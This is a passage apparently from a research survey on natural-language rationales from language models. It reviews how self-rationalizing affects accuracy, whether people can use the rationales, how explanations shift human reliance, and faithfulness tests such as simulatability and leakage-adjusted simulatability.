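| | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only (I→O) | 90.95 | 69.16 | 61.75 |
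| Self-rationalizing (I→OR) | 90.81 | 64.84 | 55.61 |
| Change from label-only | −0.14 | −4.32 | −6.14 |
| Pipeline (I→R; R→O) | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |
| Further change from self-rationalizing | −1.70 | −11.37 | −10.16 |

Explaining was almost free on e-SNLI and expensive on CoS-E. The pipeline did worst everywhere, despite having twice as many parameters.

The CoS-E scores come from validation sets of 950 and 1,221 questions, so the losses of 4.32 and 6.14 points are 41 and 75 questions. These losses are probably more than noise, since changing the learning rate moved accuracy on e-SNLI and version 1.0 by at most 1.58 points. But Narang and colleagues had earlier reached 59.4% on version 1.11 with the same recipe and model size, which is nearly four points higher. Some of the six-point loss may therefore come from training details.

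Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how well the answer can be predicted from a rationale without the input. They used rationales written by people so that poor generated text could not affect the result.

| The model reads | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationale only (R→O) | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| Input and human rationale (IR→O) | 98.72 | 90.42 | 80.84 |
| Difference | +1.05 | +5.58 | +12.21 |

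On e-SNLI the rationale alone is nearly enough to predict the answer, as one would expect, since the instructions asked crowdworkers for self-contained explanations. It is not enough on CoS-E, where explanations such as "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" were written to go with a question. Without the question, the model has to guess what was asked. Rajani and colleagues had found a similar gap on version 1.0, where BERT with human explanations scored 84.5% without the question and 89.8% with it. All these scores are higher than a real system could be expected to reach, because the people who wrote the explanations knew the answers.

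Wiegreffe and colleagues then scored rationales from different sources by the accuracy of IR→O minus that of I→O, both measured against the correct labels.

| Source of the rationales | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +7.77 | +21.26 | +19.09 |
| Self-rationalizing model | −0.86 | −6.21 | −6.06 |
| First stage of the pipeline | −1.63 | −12.11 | −12.77 |

Every set of generated rationales scored below zero, meaning that a model answered better without them. This happened because a rationale can support a wrong answer. Suppose the self-rationalizing model picks "indigestion" for the hamburger question and writes that hamburgers upset the stomach. A model that would have answered "have fun" from the question alone may then switch to "indigestion", especially since it was trained on human rationales, which were written to support the correct answer.

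The numbers fit this account closely. On version 1.11, a score of −6.06 means that the IR→O model got 61.75 − 6.06 = 55.69% right, almost exactly the self-rationalizing model's own 55.61%. The negative score there may largely restate how often that model was wrong, and a clear, honest rationale for a wrong answer would lower it just as a muddled one would. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot separate poor rationales from poor labels. (They also ran two tests of whether labels and rationales are linked inside the model, which concern faithfulness rather than accuracy.)

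### Why accuracy falls

The best-tested cause is errors passed from the pipeline's first stage to its second. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained one R→O model on human rationales, then tested it on human and generated ones. On version 1.0, its accuracy was 84.84% with human rationales, 62.00% with those from the self-rationalizing model and 53.47% with those from the pipeline's first stage. On version 1.11, the figures were 68.63%, 53.15% and 45.45%. The first stage never sees labels in training, and its rationales predict them less accurately than the self-rationalizing model's do.

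Restoring the question recovers only a little of the lost accuracy. The quality scores above imply that IR→O, reading the same pipeline rationales along with the question, would get about 57% on version 1.0 and 49% on version 1.11. That is roughly 3.5 points better than the pipeline but 12 or 13 points below the label-only model. Weak rationales therefore seem to reduce accuracy more than the missing question does. CAGE may have avoided most of this loss because BERT trained on generated explanations and could learn how much to rely on them, though nobody compared the two ways of training directly in these experiments.

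When a self-rationalizing model writes its label before its rationale, errors in the rationale cannot explain the loss in accuracy. Something about the training must make the model a worse classifier, but there is less evidence for this.

#### Too few examples

e-SNLI has about 72 times as many training examples as CoS-E v1.0, and only three labels against 6,387 different answer options. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that this is why pipelines cope better with e-SNLI, but they did not vary the size of the training set.

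Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, did vary the size of the training set. They trained models with 140 to 774 million parameters to give a label followed by a rationale. With only 1,000 NLI examples, rationales raised the accuracy of one of them, BART-Large, from 84.62% to 85.67%. With 1,000 commonsense questions and explanations from ECQA, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 50.5%, although the standard error of that gain was 1.3 points. A small training set is evidently not enough to make rationales reduce accuracy. They mainly studied whether rationales stop models from relying on shortcuts, and there too rationales tended to help when data was scarce and to hurt when it was plentiful.

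#### Poor or unsuitable rationales

Noise in the human explanations may account for some of the accuracy loss on CoS-E, but not all of it. When Narang and colleagues showed raters 100 of these explanations, a majority thought the explanation supported the answer in only 16 cases. Wiegreffe and colleagues still measured a loss of 4.32 points on version 1.0, which they found free of such noise. The loss was larger on version 1.11, but that version also has five answer options instead of three, so the difference can't be attributed to noise alone.

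Ross and colleagues shuffled the NLI explanations so that none matched its example. BART-Large then scored 0.59 points below the label-only model, with a standard error of 0.37, so the mismatched explanations removed the benefit but did little further harm.

Accurate rationales did more harm when they explained the wrong options. ECQA explains both why the right option is right and why the other options are wrong. Training on the first kind of explanation produced the 2.2-point gain mentioned above, but training on the second kind lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, and training on a combined version lowered it by 2.3. Length wasn't responsible, since the losses remained when Ross and colleagues cut the longer texts to the maximum length used for explanations of the right option. They suggest, but did not test, that explanations of wrong options have less to do with the correct answer. With the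 questions and answers unchanged, the choice of rationale changed accuracy by more than six points, as much as any loss that Wiegreffe and colleagues found for self-rationalizing models.

#### More rationale words than label words

A rationale has many more words than a label, so it can dominate the training loss. Camburu and colleagues added a weight α to counter this:

L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

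They tried values from 0.1 to 0.9, and 0.6 gave the best label accuracy. Even at 0.6, the explanation contributed much more to the loss than the label did. Their label-first decoder had a perplexity of 10.58, which corresponds to a loss of ln 10.58 ≈ 2.4 per word. A 12-word explanation therefore has a loss of about 28, while a label guessed at random from three has a loss of ln 3 ≈ 1.1. After weighting, the explanation contributes about 11 and the label at most about 0.7 on an example where the model is guessing, yet accuracy hardly changed.

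Ross and colleagues found that their self-rationalizing models did better when they were also trained on each example without its rationale. They hypothesize that models otherwise fit the rationales too closely.

Other results count against the imbalance as a general cause. Accuracy fell most on CoS-E v1.11, the dataset with the shortest rationales. They average about 7 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 12 on e-SNLI and 13 on CoS-E v1.0. Narang and colleagues removed most of the explanations from WT5's training data but kept all the labels. With only 100 explanations left, the 11-billion-parameter model's accuracy on CoS-E and e-SNLI stayed about the same. If training on rationale words had kept the model from learning as much from the labels, accuracy should have risen.

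### Prompted models

Large language models can produce rationales from a few worked examples in the prompt, without further training, but this can lower their accuracy. In *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM the same worked examples with and without human-written rationales. The rationales lowered its accuracy on e-SNLI, on a test of word meanings and on film-review sentiment. Replacing one of the human rationales with one that PaLM had written often raised accuracy, so the wording of the rationales was part of the cause.

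Wang and colleagues' remedy was to sample 40 answers to each question, each with its own rationale, and take the most common answer. This was more accurate than prompting without rationales on most tasks. The exceptions were MultiNLI, film-review sentiment and a test of whether two questions mean the same thing. They suspect that PaLM had seen these kinds of questions so often in training that it could answer from memory.

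In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 to support their answers with quotations from a document. These rationales are extractive, so the results may not carry over to free-text rationales. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to prompts with worked examples but no quotations.

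| Dataset | GPT-4, evidence first | GPT-4, label first | Gemini 1.5, evidence first | Gemini 1.5, label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | −3.2 | +0.4 | −1.8 | −0.7 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | −1.0 | +2.7 | +2.1 | +1.7 |
| WikiAttack (personal attacks) | −3.4 | +1.3 | −1.3 | +2.5 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | +7.9 | +6.1 | +6.4 | +7.2 |
| HealthFC (health questions) | +5.0 | +10.2 | +3.2 | +2.2 |

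Giving evidence clearly helped on the last two datasets but made little difference or did harm on the other three. Elbakian and Carton think longer documents benefit more. Their introduction states that the order of label and evidence does not matter, but they report significant differences for GPT-4 on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC, mostly in favour of giving the label first.

The gains may be somewhat overstated. When GPT-4 had to quote evidence first on Evidence Inference, it returned no valid quotation for 40% of the 300 articles. Its accuracy of 0.888 covers only the remaining 179, of which it judged 159 correctly. If the articles it could not quote from were also harder to judge, the measured gain is too high. Gemini 1.5's 3.2-point gain on HealthFC doesn't have this problem, because only one document lacked a valid quotation.

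In the label-first columns, GPT-4 gained 10.2 points on HealthFC even though it wrote its evidence after its answer. The evidence can't have influenced the answer, so the gain must come from the prompt, which asked for evidence and contained worked examples with quotations. Both models predate those trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering.

### Fine-tuned models in 2026

Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, fine-tuned two open models of about 8 billion parameters to decide from an investigator's report whether a death was a suspected overdose. The rationales were either a list of fixed sentences describing features of the case, such as "There is injection equipment reported on-scene," or sentences extracted from the report. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for overdoses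 and for other deaths, on 927 test reports.

| Arrangement | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Report only (label-only) | 0.811 | 0.766 |
| One model writes fixed sentences and label | 0.779 | 0.768 |
| Pipeline: report and fixed sentences | 0.812 | 0.776 |
| Pipeline: extracted sentences only | 0.778 | 0.765 |
| Pipeline: report and extracted sentences | 0.829 | 0.831 |

Writing the rationale and the label together still reduces accuracy in some newer models, but not all. Llama 3.1 lost about three points, while Qwen3 lost none.

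The pipeline that keeps the report as input did better than joint generation, the reverse of what Wiegreffe and colleagues found. Gupta and colleagues attribute the reversal to keeping the input, since the earlier pipeline had to answer from the rationale alone, and this is probably part of the reason. With Llama 3.1, however, the pipeline with fixed sentences only ties with the label-only model, so it loses no accuracy but gains none either. Its lead over joint generation is also inconsistent. On the reports for which a language model rather than an expert had identified the features, the pipeline scored higher with Llama 3.1 (0.801 against 0.762) but lower with Qwen3 (0.705 against 0.747).

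Adding extracted sentences gave the only large improvement, 6.5 points for Qwen3 and 1.8 for Llama 3.1. The small model that extracts them was trained on the combined judgements of three much larger models (27 to 70 billion parameters). Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger models, as with GPT's contribution to CAGE.

Restoring the input does not stop extraction errors from reaching the classifier, or the classifier from making its own. In one overdose case, the extractor returned only the statements that investigators found no illicit drugs and that the family knew of no drug use, and the classifier answered "no overdose" even though it also had the full report. In a second, the extractor correctly found a cut straw, a loose pill and powder in a plastic wrapper, but the classifier still answered "no overdose", apparently because it gave more weight to the family's denial.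 An expert who checked the extracted sentences before the classifier ran could have corrected the evidence in the first case, but this check would not have helped in the second, where the evidence was already correct.

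## Whether people can use the rationales

A rationale that lowers a model's accuracy may still be worth having if it helps the person who reads it. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested rationales by giving them to a second model along with the question. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave rationales to people instead. They measured human utility, which is whether a rationale helps a person answer the question. Simulatability, by contrast, is whether a person can predict the model's answer.

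### Answering before and after the rationale

Joshi and colleagues had five crowdworkers answer each question, read a rationale that a language model had written for it, and answer again. The researchers took the majority answer before and after the rationale. The questions came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, and OpenBookQA (OBQA), a set of multiple-choice questions about elementary science. The researchers avoided natural language inference (NLI) and CommonsenseQA because people already do better than models on them and would have little to learn from a rationale.

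If y is the correct answer, y_h the person's first answer and y_hr the second, a rationale falls into one of three classes:

- Useful: y_h ≠ y and y_hr = y. The person was wrong and is now right.
- Not useful: y_hr ≠ y. The person is wrong after reading it.
- Unsure: y_h = y and y_hr = y. The person was right both times, so the rationale's effect is unknown.

The rationales came from GPT-3 with six worked examples in its prompt, T5-3B fine-tuned on 128 examples, and T5-Large fine-tuned on the whole training set. Across the three models, 17.83% of the rationales on StrategyQA were "useful" and 35.00% were "not useful". On OBQA, the shares were 15.26% and 54.88%.

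The "not useful" class includes both people who were misled, because they abandoned a right answer, and people who were merely not helped, because they were wrong both times. Without knowing how many people were in each group, we can't tell whether the rationales did more good than harm. On StrategyQA, people were right 64.99% of the time after reading the rationales (17.83 + 47.16). Before reading, they were right between 47.16% of the time (the "unsure" class alone) and 82.16% (if everyone in the "not useful" class started with the right answer). The rationales may therefore have raised accuracy by as much as 17.83 points or lowered it by as much as 17.17. On OBQA, the possible range is from a gain of 15.26 points to a loss of 39.62.

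The label "useful" can also overstate how much a rationale helped, because on a yes-or-no question anyone who starts with the wrong answer and changes their mind for any reason ends up right. A rationale can also be both useful and false. One that helped people answer "Could Al Capone have read works from the Harlem Renaissance?" put the start of the Harlem Renaissance in the late 1600s. The movement began in the twentieth century, but either date leads to "yes".

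### The most accurate model had the worst rationales

The table gives the results for each model, in per cent. The last column adds "useful" and "unsure" to give the share of questions people answered correctly after reading the rationales.

| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Useful | Not useful | Unsure | People right after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | GPT-3 | 60.04 | 20.30 | 25.76 | 53.93 | 74.23 |
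| StrategyQA | T5-3B | 56.70 | 18.12 | 35.15 | 46.72 | 64.84 |
| StrategyQA | T5-Large | 67.03 | 15.06 | 44.10 | 40.82 | 55.88 |
| OBQA | GPT-3 | 55.60 | 16.06 | 54.21 | 29.71 | 45.77 |
| OBQA | T5-3B | 56.70 | 14.85 | 50.60 | 34.53 | 49.38 |
| OBQA | T5-Large | 65.72 | 14.85 | 59.83 | 25.30 | 40.15 |

On both datasets, T5-Large was the most accurate model and had the largest share of "not useful" rationales. On StrategyQA, people did 18 points better with GPT-3's rationales than with T5-Large's, although GPT-3 was 7 points less accurate. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-3 may write better simply because it has more than 200 times as many parameters as T5-Large.

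In a second comparison, which doesn't depend on differences between models, Joshi and colleagues measured how strongly the correctness of a model's answer to each question was associated with the class of its rationale. They used Theil's U, which is 0 when knowing one variable doesn't help predict the other and 1 when it allows perfect prediction. U was about 0.036 on StrategyQA and 0.022 on OBQA. For T5-Large on StrategyQA it was 0.005, so knowing whether the model got a question right was almost no use in predicting whether its rationale would help.

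This is surprising, since a rationale for a wrong answer should make the reader more likely to choose that answer. One possible reason is that many of these rationales don't contain an argument for any answer. For "Do gorillas fight with panda bears?", a model wrote only that gorillas are native to Africa and pandas to China. The reader has to draw the conclusion, and can get it right even if the model did not.

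Given this result, losing a few points of accuracy, as in the previous section, does not necessarily make a model less useful. A developer who picks the most accurate model may even get rationales that leave readers worse off.

Similarity to a human-written rationale predicted usefulness no better, with a correlation ratio of 0.041 on StrategyQA and 0.055 on OBQA. Joshi and colleagues also had people rate the rationales on eight properties, including grammar, factual correctness, new information and whether the rationale gives away the answer. No single property or pair of properties was enough to predict usefulness.

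### GEN-U: a reward for helping with related questions

A better predictor of a rationale's usefulness was whether it also helped people answer similar questions. Joshi and colleagues had GPT-3 write three kinds of related question: a rephrasing, a version with the opposite answer, and a question that needs similar reasoning. People then checked these questions. For example, the opposite-answer version of "Can the Moscow Kremlin fit inside Disney Land?" is "Is the Moscow Kremlin bigger than Disney Land?" A rationale stating that the Kremlin covers 68 acres and Disneyland 85 answers both. People got better at the related questions when they saw rationales from the "useful" class, but often got worse when they saw ones from the "not useful" class.

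GEN-U is an automatic score that replaces the people in this test with two small models:

1. One model answers each related question without the rationale, and the other answers it with the rationale.
2. A related question scores 1 if only the model with the rationale is right, 0 if both are right, and −1 if the model with the rationale is wrong.
3. The rationale's GEN-U is the score that occurs most often.

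For example, if five related questions score 1, 1, 0, −1 and 1, GEN-U is 1. Like the "not useful" class, a score of −1 doesn't distinguish a rationale that misled the model from one that failed to help. Even so, GEN-U had a Theil's U of 0.227 with human utility, which is low but well above the 0.035 for task accuracy.

Joshi and colleagues then used GEN-U as a reward to train T5-Large further on StrategyQA. Their training algorithm, Quark, marks each generated text by the size of its reward, so the model learns to write differently for high and low rewards.

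| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average GEN-U | −0.315 | −0.26 |
| Model's accuracy | 67.03% | 65.06% |
| Useful | 15.06% | 17.01% |
| Not useful | 44.10% | 40.20% |
| Unsure | 40.82% | 42.79% |

The test set has about 458 questions, so training produced roughly nine more useful rationales, 18 fewer "not useful" ones, and nine fewer correct answers from the model. People's accuracy after reading the rationales rose from 55.88% to 59.80%. These gains would be worth the model's lost accuracy if they are real, but with so few questions some of the change could be chance. Joshi and colleagues describe the drop in "not useful" rationales as the removal of misleading ones, but the "not useful" label doesn't show whether a rationale was misleading. The trained model's rationales were still less useful than GPT-3's.

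### Writing for a particular reader

None of these rationales was written for a specific audience. Fitting a rationale to the reader's education can make it easier to use, and current models will attempt this on request.

Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024), in *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*, asked four open models to classify texts and explain each answer in three sentences to a sixth-grade, middle-school, high-school or college student. They measured the results with formulas such as Flesch Reading Ease:

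FRE = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. Hsu and colleagues classify scores above 80 as sixth-grade level, 60–80 as middle school, 40–60 as high school and below 40 as college.

The models did write simpler text for younger readers, but the differences were smaller than the bands require. Hsu and colleagues report that the models' answers stayed consistent across levels. That holds for three of their four datasets. On the fourth, which concerns abusive language, three models became steadily less accurate as the requested level fell. Llama-3 went from 60.6% when explaining to a college student to 55.6% for a sixth-grader. (Mistral and Mixtral showed similar drops, but many of their outputs on this dataset were unusable.)

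Five annotators then rated 200 rationales about hate speech. They identified the requested level 23.7% of the time, while random guessing among the four levels would give 25%. Average coherence ratings ranged only from 2.94 to 3.03 out of 4. After reading the rationales, the annotators agreed with the model's label in 78.3% of cases, although the models were right only about half the time. Hate speech is partly a matter of opinion, so not all of this agreement was a mistake, but the rationales seem to have made the labels more convincing than their accuracy justified.

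Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in *ELI-WHY*, using 13,392 questions such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" They prompted GPT-4 to answer for readers with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education. In their first human study, participants took the role of a teacher and judged which level each explanation suited. Their judgements matched the intended level for about 50% of GPT-4's explanations, which covered 400 questions, and for 79% of the explanations that the researchers had collected from websites, which covered 40 questions. They judged most of GPT-4's explanations to be at high-school level.

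The readability formula shows a similar pattern. GPT-4's explanations averaged 53.8 for elementary school, 45.5 for high school and 34.7 for graduate school. By the bands above, the elementary-school explanations are at a high-school level. The explanations did get longer with each level, from 4.6 sentences to 8.5, and used more uncommon words.

In the second study, adults with different levels of education read explanations for 40 questions and reported whether each one introduced a new concept and, if so, whether they could connect it to something they already knew. An explanation counted as informative only if both were true. Participants who found nothing new got the version for the next level up, and those who couldn't connect the new concept got the version for the next level down. The website explanations were about 20% more informative than GPT-4's in relative terms. For people with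 graduate degrees in physics, only 19% of questions had a GPT-4 explanation that was both informative and written for their level.

Physics graduates seldom learn much from an answer to a general question, which probably explains part of that low figure. Explanations written for the wrong level can't be the cause, because Joshi, He and colleagues used only GPT-4 explanations that participants in the first study had matched to the intended level. These readers judged explanations by how much they learned, and none had to use one to make a decision.

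### Decisions with newer models

In three experiments from 2025 and 2026, people saw a model's answer with or without an explanation, and the researchers reported separately how well people did when the answer was right and when it was wrong. In all three, the researchers chose the cases so that 40 to 50% of the model's answers were wrong.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer two-choice factual questions using responses written by GPT-4o. They chose questions that most people get wrong without help. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates, 25 per group, to judge whether DeepSeek R1 had solved problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow the subject but not solve the problems.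 Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5.

The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. The overall figures for Kim and colleagues are averages of the two columns before them.

| Study | What people saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
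|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 |
| | Answer and explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 | 47.7 |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60.4 | 45.8 | 53.8 |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 42.0 | 58.3 |
| | Full reasoning trace | 75.0 | 46.0 | 60.4 |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 53.1 | 60.4 |
| Cohen and colleagues | Answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
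| | Answer and explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people agree with GPT-4o more often, both when its answer was right and when it was wrong. This raised people's accuracy by 11.0 points when the answer was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong, so the overall effect depends on how often the model is wrong. If these effects stayed the same with a model that is right 90% of the time, explanations would raise average accuracy by about 9.4 points, but people would still be worse at catching the model's errors.

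Links to sources without an explanation raised people's accuracy to 73.4% when the model's answer was right and to 31.8% when it was wrong. Adding an explanation to the links brought accuracy back down to 23.1% when the answer was wrong.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. Their figures support this for one-sided explanations, which raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% with no explanation to 58.0%. The figures don't support it for full traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points but left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged at 54.0%. People accepted the fewest wrong answers, 46.9%, when shown arguments for and against. Each of these percentages is based on about 100 judgements, however, so chance could produce a difference of seven points.

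Cohen and colleagues found the clearest benefit. ChatGPT-5's explanations helped students use its right answers and reject its wrong ones, raising their scores from 48.5% to 72.5%. These students outscored both the model itself (60% on the same questions) and students who read explanations written by experts (55.5%). Each group had only 20 students, but the difference is large. Students still failed to correct more than half of the model's errors.

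Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students answered alone, again after seeing the model's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but not their average confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a scale of 1 to 5. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81, although their accuracy was slightly lower, at 48.8%.

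*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with similar results. In it, 320 people predicted from a short profile whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Adding a neutral explanation made people follow the prediction significantly more often, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between any of the groups. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, and extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down.

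Readers can check an explanation of an LSAT answer against the passage on the screen, which a flawed step would contradict. Income predictions don't come with an argument that readers can check. Similarly, readers can't determine from a profile whether a student passed, so an explanation can only make the prediction sound more reasonable. The visual puzzles fit this account less well, since everything needed to solve them is also on the screen. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers struggle to translate a verbal explanation back into shapes. They also note that their experiments differ in the task, the model and the quality of its explanations, so the cause remains uncertain.

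Kim and colleagues have some direct evidence that a checkable flaw in an explanation helps people reject a wrong answer. Three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it was consistent, so they still accepted the wrong answer about 70% of the time when the explanation had a visible error.

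### What readers prefer and what helps them find errors

Many researchers ask people to rate explanations, as Liu and colleagues did for MPII, because collecting ratings is much cheaper than running experiments on how explanations affect decisions. The two methods sometimes give the same result. On the LSAT questions, students rated ChatGPT-5's explanations highest, and those explanations also helped them most.

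In other experiments, people judged answers less accurately when they found the AI's reasoning trace helpful. Palod and colleagues asked whether each explanation helped people understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes for 56.5% of the reasoning traces, which DeepSeek R1 had produced on the way to its answer, and for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they judged the answer correctly 66.7% of the time.

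In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of laying out GPT-5's reasoning, including a plain chain of thought, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of subproblems. They planted a single error in some of the texts and asked 50 people to find it. Participants preferred the plans and subproblems but were better at finding errors in the plain chain of thought. They also reported more errors in error-free texts when these were in the formats they preferred. Trust also seems to make errors harder to find. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who agreed with a chain of thought and had more trust in it detected fewer of the errors planted in it.

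### Rewarding explanations for the decisions people make

Developers can train directly on people's decisions if neither accuracy nor preference reliably indicates usefulness. GEN-U used small language models to approximate these decisions. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 21,263 real decisions from 2,452 people, who judged whether a person or an AI had written short posts. Each post came with a list of features to look for but no verdict on who wrote it.

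The researchers used these decisions to train a simulator that estimates q, the probability that a person who sees a given post and explanation will decide correctly. They then trained the language model Qwen 3.6 to write explanations, with log q as the main reward. The logarithm penalizes explanations most heavily when they are likely to mislead. For example, lowering q from 0.5 to 0.25 loses as much reward as lowering it from 1 to 0.5.

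A new experiment with 1,277 people compared the result with several alternatives.

| Explanations | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2% |
| Untrained Qwen 3.6 | 51.2% |
| Trained on decisions simulated by a language model | 55.2% |
| Trained on human decisions | 63.8% |

Training on human preferences, or on whether the model's own verdict was correct, gave results between the second and third rows. On a second task, guessing a politician's party from a speech, explanations from a model trained on human decisions raised people's accuracy from 50.7% to 61.7%. These gains are much larger than GEN-U's. The training data probably matter a great deal, since the same training with simulated decisions did over eight points worse. A language model acting as the participant was right 76.4% of the time with explanations that left people near chance, so it was a poor substitute for them.

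It is less clear whether people learned from the explanations what to look for or took them as hints about the model's verdict. Before this training, most explanations of AI-written posts pointed to features that suggest a human author, such as informal emotional words. Afterwards, 81.4% pointed to features that suggest an AI. Shu and colleagues had no group that saw only the verdict, and such a group might have done as well or better. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the listed features influenced the model's own judgement.

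## Testing whether a rationale reflects the model's computation

Shu and colleagues could train explanations to improve people's decisions because they could observe those decisions, but nobody can observe the true reason for a model's answer in the same way. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) describes the usual workaround, which is to change the model's input and judge the explanation by how the prediction changes. Each test checks a condition that a faithful rationale should meet. Failing a test is therefore evidence against the rationale, but passing rules out only one way it could be unfaithful.

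Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the tests in use by 2020:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently must then be unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. Its explanations should then be similar too.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Deletion scores such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency rely on this.

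Jacovi and Goldberg list these assumptions without endorsing them. They also point out that a few well-chosen cases can disprove faithfulness, while proving it could require checking every possible input.

"Faithful" also has two meanings, which *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes. Causal faithfulness means the answer depends on the written reasoning, so only reasoning written before the answer can have it. Explanatory faithfulness means the text describes how the model decided, which an explanation written afterwards can also do. Several of the conflicting results below come from tests of different kinds of faithfulness.

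### Whether the label and the rationale depend on the same things

Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests for self-rationalizing models. The first, robustness equivalence, adds random noise to the numerical representation of every input word. If some level of noise ruins the rationale but not the label, or vice versa, the two cannot be strongly linked.

T5 passed this test. On the hamburger question, it kept answering "have fun" with a sensible explanation while the noise variance was 15 or less. At 20, it no longer gave that answer and wrote that "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across CoS-E v1.0, accuracy fell most steeply between 15 and 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20. The other two datasets gave similar results. This is weak evidence, though, because both outputs come from one network processing the same damaged input, so heavy noise could ruin both at once even if the model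 computed them separately.

The second test, feature importance agreement, is more specific:

1. Use gradients to score how much each input word affects the label and, separately, how much it affects the rationale.
2. Mask the 10, 20 or 30% of words that matter most for the label, in both the training and the test data, and retrain the model.
3. Check whether its rationales get worse than they do after masking random words.
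4. Repeat with the words that matter most for the rationale, and check the labels.

T5 passed in both directions on all three datasets. Retraining adapts the model to masked text, which plain deletion tests don't do, but the retrained model is no longer quite the one whose rationales are being tested.

Passing this test shows that the same words matter to the label and the rationale, but they could matter for different reasons. The invented NLI model answers "contradiction" whenever the input contains "driving". A separate component would also need that word to write that someone inside a store is not inside a moving car. The label and rationale would then depend on the same word, even though the stated reason played no part in choosing the label. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore call both properties necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

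### Predicting the model's answers from its rationales

If a rationale describes how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will answer. Simulatability measures this as

simulatability = accuracy(IR→Ô) − accuracy(I→Ô)

where Ô is the label that the model itself gave, right or wrong. The observer can be a person or a second model. The rationale quality scores discussed earlier had the same form but used correct labels, so they measured help with the task.

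A rationale can score well here by giving the label away. For example, the rationale "The answer is 'have fun'" lets any observer predict the answer but explains nothing. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) say a rationale leaks if an observer can predict the label from it without seeing the input. They estimate that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and about 97% of those in e-SNLI leak. They don't consider leaking explanations bad, but they want to measure what an explanation contributes beyond revealing the label.

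Their score, LAS, computes the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking rationales, then averages the two with equal weight:

LAS = ½ (gain among non-leaking + gain among leaking)

Suppose 90 of 100 rationales leak the label. For those 90, the observer predicts 70 labels correctly from the input alone and 88 with the rationale, a gain of 20 points. For the other 10, the number correct falls from 7 to 5, a loss of 20 points. Plain simulatability is 93% − 77% = 16 points, but LAS averages the changes in the two groups, so it is (20 − 20) / 2 = 0.

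The table gives LAS in percentage points for several ways of producing explanations with T5, and for human explanations.

| Source of the explanations | SNLI | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.31 | 14.73 |
| One explanation per option, then a choice between options | 6.74 | 10.32 |
| Explanation from the input, then a label from both | 0.55 | 3.76 |
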